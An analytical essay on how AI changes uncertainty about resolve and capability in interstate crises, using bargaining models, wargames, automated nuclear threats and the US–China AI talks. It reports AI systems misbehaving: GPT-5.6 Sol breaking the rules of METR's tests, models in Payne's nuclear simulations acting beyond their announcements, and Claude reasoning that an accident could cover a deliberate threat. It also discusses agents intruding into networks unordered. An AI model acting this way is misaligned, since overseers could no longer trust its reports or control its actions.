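In *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) say the United States lost a tenth of its aircrew in the Vietnam War. They compare this with 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, which caused no pilot casualties. People flew those drones remotely. Autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets themselves, would need even fewer people.

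Cheap deployments can make bluffing worthwhile. Suppose B has an even chance of winning a territory in a war that would cost it 20, and A does not know whether B values the territory at 10 or 100. Before costs, B expects 5 or 50 from fighting, so it will fight only if it values the territory at 100. If it does, it can prove this with a mobilisation that costs 15, because it would not spend 15 to get a territory it valued at 10. But if B can move uncrewed forces to the border for 1, it would do so at either valuation in the hope that A gives way, so A learns nothing from the move.

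How much this matters depends on whether A can hurt B at home. If A is too weak to do so, uncrewed forces may reduce B's losses from the war itself, say from 20 to 2. Both types of B would then fight, so A can believe B's threat without knowing which type it faces. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states to threaten weak ones successfully with very cheap deployments.

If A can bomb B's cities, B still loses 20 by fighting, and A still needs to know how much B cares. Sterbenz and Trager expect states of similar strength to keep using expensive signals, such as a tripwire force, a garrison too small to win but whose loss would draw its country into the war. They think risking soldiers' lives will become a stronger signal as it becomes less necessary.

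Strong states may have a different difficulty. Private diplomacy often persuades because the state making a demand is running a risk, and a state that is sure to win runs very little. Sterbenz and Trager expect these states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, which makes backing down more damaging for both sides and war more likely. Strong states may also pursue disputes they used to ignore. In the example, a B whose war costs are only 2 would fight for a territory it values at 10. Its rivals then have to guess which of many minor disputes B will pursue. The bargaining model leaves out this doubt about intentions because it takes one dispute as given.

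The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which a fictional country shot down an American aircraft. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), all three teams that lost airmen approved strikes on the country's forces, and two of them also sent troops to recover the wreckage and remains. None of the four teams that lost a drone approved strikes. If three of the seven teams would have approved strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance that those were exactly the three that lost airmen is one in 35.

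The drone teams' restraint makes such an incident less likely to lead to war. But a rival that has shot down a drone without being struck in return still does not know what the United States would do if it shot down a plane with airmen aboard. All four drone teams thought some response was necessary, partly because doing nothing could raise doubts about American resolve. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, similarly warns that a rival may read a signal differently from how the state sending it intended.

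### Why cheap fighting may make threats more believable

The political scientist Amy Zegart draws the opposite conclusion in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats*. In the Stanford News article *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she lists three advantages of drones for coercion: they can keep fighting for a long time, make precise punishment certain, and change the relative costs of war. She had already suggested in a Hoover Institution essay that cheap signals might work better than sending troops. The 259 foreign military officers she surveyed considered costly signals less credible than theorists assume.

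Her argument is clearest in a long war. In 1941 Japan hoped that the United States would tire of its losses. A state that fought mostly with machines would give its rivals less reason for that hope, so they would be less likely to underestimate its resolve. They might hope instead to destroy the machines faster than the state's factories could replace them, but that is a judgement about capability.

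Grieco and Hutto disagree in the case of terrorism, finding that armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorists, according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). Constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make terrorism more dangerous for the terrorists, but they also make it harder to issue a clear, believable threat or to reassure the target that the strikes will stop if it complies. Neither their work nor Zegart's survey of officers tests a crisis between two states that both use AI.

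The bargaining model partly supports Zegart. In the earlier resolve case, A makes the offer, each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs A 0.1 and B either 0 or 0.2. Suppose that uncrewed forces halve the cost of war for any state that has them. A then risks war under these conditions:

| Who has uncrewed forces | A's cost of war | B's cost of war | A risks war if the chance that B is unresolved is above |
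|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0 or 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0 or 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Only B | 0.10 | 0 or 0.1 | 1/2 |
| Only A | 0.05 | 0 or 0.2 | 1/5 |

As before, lowering B's cost of fighting makes its two types more alike, so A has less to gain by gambling. If only A's cost falls, A loses less when the gamble fails, so it gambles more readily. Uncrewed forces do not add to A's doubt about B's costs in any row. Even if A does not know how many lives B's machines would save, B's cost is still between 0 and 0.2, unless AI also makes war more destructive.

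### Threats that a machine would carry out

A leader who threatens another nuclear power may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would invite the destruction of the leader's own country. A computer would follow its instructions whatever the consequences, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a state can make a nuclear threat more believable by automating it, as a driver can win a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

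The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, its sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they found one and the system could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) recalls that the film *Dr. Strangelove* had already made the point that a doomsday machine is useless if its owner keeps it secret.

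Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument on 800 members of the British public in 2023. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Half read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and half that an AI system would launch automatically. The AI group put the chance of a nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the Putin group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent in the two groups supported crossing it.

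Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment in two more studies, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 members of parliament, and dropped the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. All three studies gave some support to the argument, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent.

In every version, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version it also confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, a rival might have to guess, though even a small suspicion could be enough to deter it. Suppose that NATO would gain 1 by intervening safely and lose 10 if Russia responded with a nuclear weapon. NATO should intervene only if it thinks the chance of a nuclear response is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If a human leader would launch with a probability of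 5 per cent, NATO should intervene. If a machine would certainly launch when on, and the human leader would decide when it was off, NATO should hold back once it thinks there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that the machine is on.

But a state could announce such a machine and leave it off, or build in a secret override. A rational rival would expect this, so the announcement alone proves little. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could also demonstrate the system or stake its leader's reputation on it, but neither would show whether the software contains an override. The rival cannot inspect the code, so this threat is hard to judge for the same reason that AI capability is.

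The rival's doubt here is about whether a machine controls the decision to fight. Delegating that decision does not change what a war would cost the state or how much it values the prize, and a rival that knew both exactly would still have to guess whether the machine was on. In the model, delegation works like a leader's public promise to fight, since both commit the state to a war it might otherwise avoid.

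*Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of the study (2025), suggests that threatened states could weaken such threats by declaring that they will not back down, which could leave both sides committed to incompatible positions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this danger a commitment race. It adds that commitments made through AI may be believable only if people cannot intervene, which gives states a reason to delegate more to AI.

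It is unclear whether any state would go this far. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that laws and international agreements are obstacles, that opponents could manipulate the data an AI system relies on, and that no nuclear wars exist to provide training data. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count Russia among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge. Since scholars disagree about Russia's public commitments, a rival may also struggle to judge what systems Russia has built.

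### Leaders who take advice from AI

AI can influence a crisis even if it cannot launch weapons. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) argues that AI systems are already beginning to affect whether and when states go to war. Rivals often judge a leader's resolve by how that leader behaved in earlier crises, but that record may be a poor guide if the leader has since started to rely on an AI adviser.

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran survey experiments in which American national security practitioners had to make decisions in a crisis between states. They found that AI use by friendly and rival forces significantly affected those decisions. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lin-Greenberg notes that many theories of conflict depend on how leaders perceive a rival's behaviour. If the practitioners are typical, a state cannot assume that its rival will respond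 to an AI system as it would to a person doing the same thing. The experiments do not show whether AI made the practitioners' decisions harder to predict.

Jensen and colleagues tested the advice that eight language models give to states. They used 76 scenarios in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate, and 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which state the model was advising, added alarming sentences to some of the escalation scenarios, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

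In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

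A leader who consulted one of these models could therefore get different advice in two identical crises. But Jensen and colleagues did not test people on the scenarios, so they cannot say whether human advisers would be more consistent. They also used a setting that leaves some randomness in the models' answers. A leader may reject the advice, too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects leaders in a crisis to be reluctant to hand the final decision to AI, and thinks AI could improve their judgement by challenging their assumptions.

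A rival might find an AI adviser easier to study than a human one, because it can question the AI repeatedly. If state B knows which commercial model state A uses, B can ask it the same question a thousand times, telling it that it is advising A, and count how often it gives each answer. B cannot do this with A's national security adviser. But B would also need to know A's instructions to the model and the documents A gave it, since Jensen and colleagues warn that these could change its behaviour.

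*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in total, in which the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers, with one model on each side. Every turn, each model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels its actions went beyond its announcements 70 per cent of the time, and its opponents did not learn to expect this.

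GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline, and its opponents came to see it as restrained. It won six of the eight with a deadline. In one of these, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces in the last turn because it had often threatened more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

These results show that a record from one kind of crisis can mislead a rival in another. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. He also gave the leaders personalities and told the models that one leader was unpredictable, so some of the unpredictability came from his instructions.

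Unreliable advice creates doubt about intentions, which the bargaining model can partly represent. If B's adviser sometimes recommends fighting, then to A it is as if B's cost of war could lie anywhere in a wider range. B might even refuse a settlement that is better for it than any war, as a state with a negative cost of war would.

### Actions that nobody ordered

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, may also do something its operators never intended. GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of METR's tests, and an agent that ignored its limits in the same way while working on a computer network could enter another state's system.

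Suppose A finds that B's AI agents have entered the network that controls A's air defences. Before the intrusion, A thought there was a 20 per cent chance that B was planning an attack, and a 60 per cent chance that B would break into the network if it was. If B's agents would never enter the network when B was not planning an attack, A can be certain that B is planning one. If there was a 10 per cent chance that they would enter by accident, the chance that B is planning an attack is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60 per cent. If there was a 30 per cent chance of such an accident, it is only 33 per cent. A may therefore retaliate for an accident or dismiss real preparations for war. B can say that the intrusion was an accident, but it would say the same if it were planning to attack.

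Payne's simulation included accidents of this kind. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the program had escalated a lesser choice. After Claude had an accident, its reasoning was that the accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

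Automated systems can also react to one another in ways nobody planned. Sterbenz and Trager cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs caused an extreme swing in share prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states could reduce the danger with confidence-building measures like those Cold War rivals designed to help them avoid accidental war.

An accident creates doubt about B's control of its agents, but it does not change B's costs or what B wants. A may also learn more from it about B's capability than about B's resolve, because A now knows that B's agents can get into the network, whether or not anyone ordered the intrusion.

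### Comparing the effects on resolve and capability

Uncertainty about the odds of winning can grow much larger than uncertainty about the costs of war. Better weapons could widen the range of possible odds until either side might be almost certain to win, while less costly fighting narrows the range of possible costs, since a state's cost of war cannot be negative. So if uncrewed forces were AI's only effect on resolve, AI would add much more uncertainty about capability than about resolve.

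The argument that AI makes resolve harder to read is stronger for leaders who rely on AI advice and for machines that act without orders. The limit on costs does not apply to either, since both can lead a state to fight when it would do better to settle. But some of this uncertainty is about software, such as whether a launch system has an override or which model advises a leader, and these facts are hidden in the same way as the quality of a missile's guidance. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that information about AI capabilities will influence how states manage escalation, but that human decisions will remain central.

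The existing experiments cannot show which effect is larger, because each tests only one side of the question. A better test would be a wargame between two teams that each know their own forces and the worst terms they would accept. Before bargaining, each team would estimate its chance of winning and the worst terms the other would accept. Researchers would run some games with AI-enabled forces and advisers and some without, then compare how much AI added to each kind of error, measuring both as shares of the disputed territory. Lin-Greenberg found a difference between losing airmen and losing a drone with only seven teams, but detecting smaller differences would take many more.

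## What added uncertainty about capability would do in a crisis

If AI mainly makes capability harder to judge, its effect on a crisis depends on how much it widens the range of possible odds and how it changes the cost of fighting. Fey and Ramsay's cost threshold can be used to compare the two. The numbers below only illustrate the theory, because nobody has estimated how far hidden AI capability would move the odds in a real war.

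### Wider odds and cheaper wars

Suppose A and B both hide their strength, and each side's hidden strength can move the odds by up to 0.1. By the formula in the earlier worked example, the cost threshold is also 0.1. If war would cost the two sides a combined 0.16, some bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

AI could remove that guarantee by widening the range of possible odds. If each side's hidden strength could move the odds by up to 0.3, the threshold would rise to 0.3 and no procedure could guarantee peace. AI could also remove it by lowering the combined cost of war. If uncrewed forces cut that cost to 0.08 and the range of odds stayed the same, the cost would fall below the threshold of 0.1. Widening the range has the larger effect in this example, leaving the combined cost 0.14 below the threshold, compared with 0.02 when the cost falls.

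The threshold is half as high if only B has a secret, because A then has no hidden strength to be confident about. The table's last column gives the risk of war in that case if A makes a single offer.

| | Most that hidden strength can move the odds | Combined cost of war | Threshold if both hide their strength | Threshold if only B does | Risk of war if only B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0% |
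| Wider odds | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 47% |
| Cheaper war | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Both changes | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 73% |

If only B has a secret, some negotiating procedure could still guarantee peace after either change, though not after both. A single offer from A would not guarantee it, because A would gamble on B being weak. So peace is harder to guarantee when both rivals hide their AI than when only one does, and much depends on how they negotiate.

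AI could also have the opposite effect. Better surveillance would narrow the range of odds, and attacks on power grids or hospitals would make war more damaging.

### Striking first out of fear

The table leaves out any advantage from attacking first. Suppose A and B share a territory equally, war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and each has an even chance of winning if both are ready. As in the earlier example, a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance to 0.55. Each side gets 0.5 from peace and 0.45 from a surprise attack, so neither attacks.

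Now A begins to suspect that B's AI has found a way into the network that controls A's forces. If B used it to disarm A, A would have only a 0.1 chance of winning, and its war payoff would be zero. Suppose that A can prevent this by attacking first. If A puts the chance of a disarming attack at *h*, waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *h*). This is less than the 0.45 A expects from attacking once *h* is above 10 per cent, so a fairly small suspicion is enough to make A attack.

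If B knows that A is worried, it has to consider that A might attack, even if B has found nothing. A surprise attack by A would leave B with 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so B does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above a third. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

B cannot easily reassure A. It can show A a missile, but it cannot show that it has not discovered a flaw, and its denial would prove nothing, since it would also deny a flaw it had found. In most of the earlier examples, a weak state gained by passing for a strong one, but here a weak B would like A to recognise its weakness.

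A has other ways to protect itself. If it kept some forces off the network, so that a disarming attack left it with a 0.4 chance of winning, it would wait until its suspicion passed 25 per cent. It could also let local commanders act alone if they lost contact with headquarters, but that would make an accidental war more likely.

AI development also adds to the uncertainty about arming that can lead to preventive war, because a government may not know whether a rival is training a system that would give it a lasting military advantage. If the government believed the rival was doing so, it might also doubt that the rival would keep any agreement once it had that advantage. This commitment problem would remain even if the two sides agreed on their current chances of winning a war.

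### Doubt as a deterrent

The opposite view is that doubt about a rival's strength makes states careful. The earlier paired cases give this view some support, because A made a more cautious offer to a B that might be strong than to a B that might be resolved. The argument is stronger if an attacker could lose much more than it could gain.

Suppose state A would gain 1 by attacking a weak state and lose 4 by attacking a strong one. A should attack only if it thinks the chance that its opponent is weak is above 80 per cent. If 30 per cent of possible opponents are strong and A cannot tell which, it attacks none of them, though it would attack the weak 70 per cent if it could identify them. Secrecy therefore protects the weak states. But if only 10 per cent are strong, A attacks them all, including the strong ones it would have left alone had it known their strength.

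Baliga and Sjöström have also modeled this kind of deterrence. In their model, a small state refuses arms inspections so that a stronger state cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. They find that this ambiguity can substitute for real weapons, which gives the small state less reason to acquire them. In the example above, however, doubt protects weak Bs only while at least a fifth of Bs are strong.

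Iraq shows how the same doubt can affect two rivals differently. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors concluded that Saddam Hussein had encouraged uncertainty about his chemical and biological weapons partly to deter Iran. Iran did not attack, but it might not have attacked anyway. The uncertainty also helped the American government make its case for invading.

AI could strengthen this kind of deterrence. If Edward Geist is right that AI will help deception more than detection, a state planning a disarming strike will face more decoys and have less reason to be sure of its targets.

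The two views differ mainly on what the hidden capability would do. A has a reason to wait if it would let B survive an attack and hit back, but a reason to act quickly if it would let B disarm A. With AI, A may be unable to tell which kind of capability B has. Software that tracks A's missile launchers could help B intercept missiles after A had fired them, or destroy the launchers before A could fire.

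To be deterred by uncertainty, A must also recognize that it is uncertain. A government that has persuaded itself that its own AI is far ahead will not be cautious, however little it knows about B.

### What nuclear weapons change

Fey and Ramsay note that a peaceful procedure always exists if war would cost the two sides together at least as much as the disputed good is worth. The threshold cannot be higher than that, because neither side's chance of winning can be more than 1. They add that few real conflicts are this costly, but a nuclear war over a piece of territory would be.

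Even a small chance that a war would turn nuclear can be enough to make a guarantee of peace possible. Suppose a nuclear war would cost each side ten times the value of the territory, or 20 times in total. When AI widened the odds in the earlier example, the combined cost of war fell short of the threshold by 0.14 times the territory's value. A 0.7 per cent chance of nuclear escalation (0.14/20) would make up the difference. With less costly fighting as well, the chance would have to be 1.1 per cent. If two nuclear powers both believe that a war over Taiwan, say, would carry at least this much risk, hidden AI capability need not rule out a guarantee of peace, though they would still have to find the right procedure and use it.

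Lesser disputes may not benefit from added uncertainty about capability. If neither side believes that a clash between drones over a reef, or an attack on a port's computers, could lead to nuclear war, each expects to risk only the losses of conventional fighting. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which a limited attack looks safer the more confident both sides are that neither will use nuclear weapons. Uncrewed forces and cyberattacks also do most to reduce the losses from fighting in these disputes.

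The paradox means that a safety measure can make peace less certain. Suppose better control over launch decisions cut the chance of escalation from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected combined cost of war would fall from 0.36 to 0.26, below the threshold of 0.3, so no procedure could guarantee peace any longer. This is a poor reason to leave the danger in place, since the same measure halves the chance that a war would turn nuclear.

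Nuclear weapons also make war more damaging for an attacker only if they would survive the attack. Suppose B already holds half the territory and thinks its AI could find all of A's missiles. B would gain at most the other half by attacking, and if A retaliated, B would lose ten times the value of the whole territory. B would therefore need to be about 95 per cent sure of destroying every missile for an attack to be worthwhile. Fearon's doubts about testing such a strike suggest that a careful government would rarely be that confident. But A cannot see how confident B is, so it might put its forces on higher alert or threaten to launch early. Either step would lower crisis stability, even if B never meant to attack.

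### Payments and penalties from outside

When the cost of war falls below the threshold, Fey and Ramsay's remedy is a subsidy from a third state equal to the shortfall. In the illustrations, the subsidy would be 2 per cent of the territory's value if AI only made war cheaper, 14 per cent if it only widened the range of possible odds, and 22 per cent if it did both.

A guarantee from a third state could replace a subsidy. If the guarantor could impose a penalty of 0.07 on whichever side attacked first, the war payoffs of the two strongest types would fall by 0.14 in total, which is enough to restore a peaceful procedure when AI widens the odds. Unlike a subsidy, which the guarantor has to pay whenever peace holds, a penalty that deters attack costs it nothing. But both rivals must believe that the guarantor would carry out its threat, and if it would have to fight to do so, they could also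 misjudge its hidden AI capability.

Neither remedy suits the United States and China well. A third party would need enough wealth or power to make a difference to both, and no other state has that much.

### How a test can raise the risk of war

A government can also learn about a rival's weapons by watching them in use. European states sent observers to the American Civil War, and the air battles over Lebanon in 1982 gave evidence about how American and Soviet aircraft compared. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) gives both examples and shows that partial evidence of this kind can make war more likely in a given case, even when the evidence is accurate and reduces uncertainty.

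In his model, B knows the odds of victory and A does not. A thinks its own chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before making its only offer, A sees one piece of news, such as a test result. The probability that the news is good for A equals A's true chance of winning, so A usually gets bad news when B is strong and good news when B is weak.

Suppose war costs each side 0.08. Without any news, A demands 0.92, and B refuses if A's chance of winning is below 0.84. The risk of war is therefore 84 per cent, which is so high because A knows almost nothing. The news changes this as follows:

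- After bad news, A lowers its demand to 0.76, and B refuses only if A's chance of winning is below 0.68. But the news has also made it more likely that B is that strong, and the risk of war rises to 90 per cent.
- After good news, A raises its demand slightly, to 0.93. Weak Bs are now more likely, and the risk falls to 73 per cent.

After bad news, A lowers its demand, but not by enough to keep the risk of war from rising. Lowering it further would avoid war with a few more types of B, but it would also give something away to every weaker type that would have accepted the higher demand, and the costs of war are too low to make that worthwhile. Fey proves that bad news raises the risk whenever the combined cost of war is below a quarter of the value of the good.

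Good and bad news are equally likely before the test, so the average risk with a test is about 81 per cent, slightly lower than without one, although the test raises the risk half the time.

The effect depends on how wide the range of odds is compared with the cost of war. The table applies Fey's method to the two AI illustrations in which only B has a secret. As before, the probability of good news equals A's true chance of winning.

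| Range of A's possible odds | Combined cost of war | Risk with no news | After bad news | After good news | Average with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (Fey's case) | 0.16 | 84% | 90% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.35 to 0.65 (wider odds) | 0.16 | 47% | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 (cheaper war) | 0.08 | 20% | 14% | 24% | 19% |

A single test reveals less when the range of odds is narrower, because strong and weak Bs then produce more similar results. In the second row, either result lowers the risk slightly. In the third row, good news raises the risk because it leads A to gamble a little more. Fey finds the same in his case when the combined cost is above three-quarters of the value of the good.

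More tests do not reliably solve the problem. Fey shows that with five tests and a combined cost below about 0.12, the results have at least a one-in-six chance of raising the risk of war. With nine tests, that chance is at least 90 per cent if costs are low enough. The risk falls to zero at every cost only when the number of tests becomes very large.

Fey adds a round of offers before the test to check whether a weak B would settle to avoid being exposed. Every type of B refuses the first offer and waits. A knows that only the weakest Bs would want to settle early, so it would demand too much from any B that did.

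Fey thinks these results help explain why studies disagree about whether information from the battlefield ends wars. He also cites a model by Arena and Wolford in which a government chooses how much to spend on intelligence and may learn something that makes war more likely.

In Fey's model, A receives information about B whether or not B wants it to, as when A watches B fight a third state. But B would choose what to show at an arranged demonstration, and Lindsey's work on the military disadvantages of disclosure suggests that B would leave out whatever depends on surprise. An AI system's next update might also make the demonstration's results out of date.

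### Shared methods and incident channels

Two rivals could compare how they test AI without showing each other the results. Doing so would expose few secrets, and if they agreed how to count results such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, they would have one less reason to disagree about the same data. Goldstein also recommends more investment in measuring AI capabilities, to reduce the chance that people and AI systems disagree about who would win a war between them.

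Better methods can raise the risk of war if the results stay secret. In the earlier example of a secret test, if an exchange of methods raised the accuracy of B's test from 70 to 80 per cent, the risk of war would rise from zero to a half. Shared methods help most when both sides see the same results.

An incident channel is meant for a different problem, the risk that A mistakes an accident for an attack. In the earlier example where accidental intrusions were fairly common, A's estimate of the chance that B was planning an attack rose from 20 to 33 per cent when A found B's agents in its air-defence network.

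Suppose that B now reports 80 per cent of its accidents through the channel and tells A how its agents got in. If B were planning an attack, it would not do this, because A would close the gap. A can therefore treat a reported intrusion as an accident, provided B has no other way in. A denial would be less believable, because B gives up nothing by making one. But when A finds an intrusion that B has not reported, its estimate of the probability that B is planning an attack rises to 71 per cent, because only a fifth of accidents now go unreported. The channel could therefore do harm if B often fails to notice what its own agents have done.

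### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have begun to work on both of these arrangements. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Their negotiators discussed AI in September, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that first round, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

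After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also included a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

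In November, Bessent said the two governments were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. In a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also said he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". UDN reported that the next round was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

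Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026). Xinhua's account is similar to Bessent's but less specific about military operations.

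The commitment did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has said how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

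If both governments kept this promise, it would reduce one doubt about intentions, since neither would have to wonder whether a machine could start a war by itself. But neither would learn how good the other's military AI is. They wouldn't learn this from exchanging testing practices either, at least as Bessent described it, because the exchange concerns methods and models awaiting release. Washington is also still trying to protect its lead. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep it, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

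The armed forces hold separate talks. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officials from the two defence ministries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. By early December they had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had disclosed after Xi's visit in September. Progress was slow partly because officials in the American administration disagreed about it.
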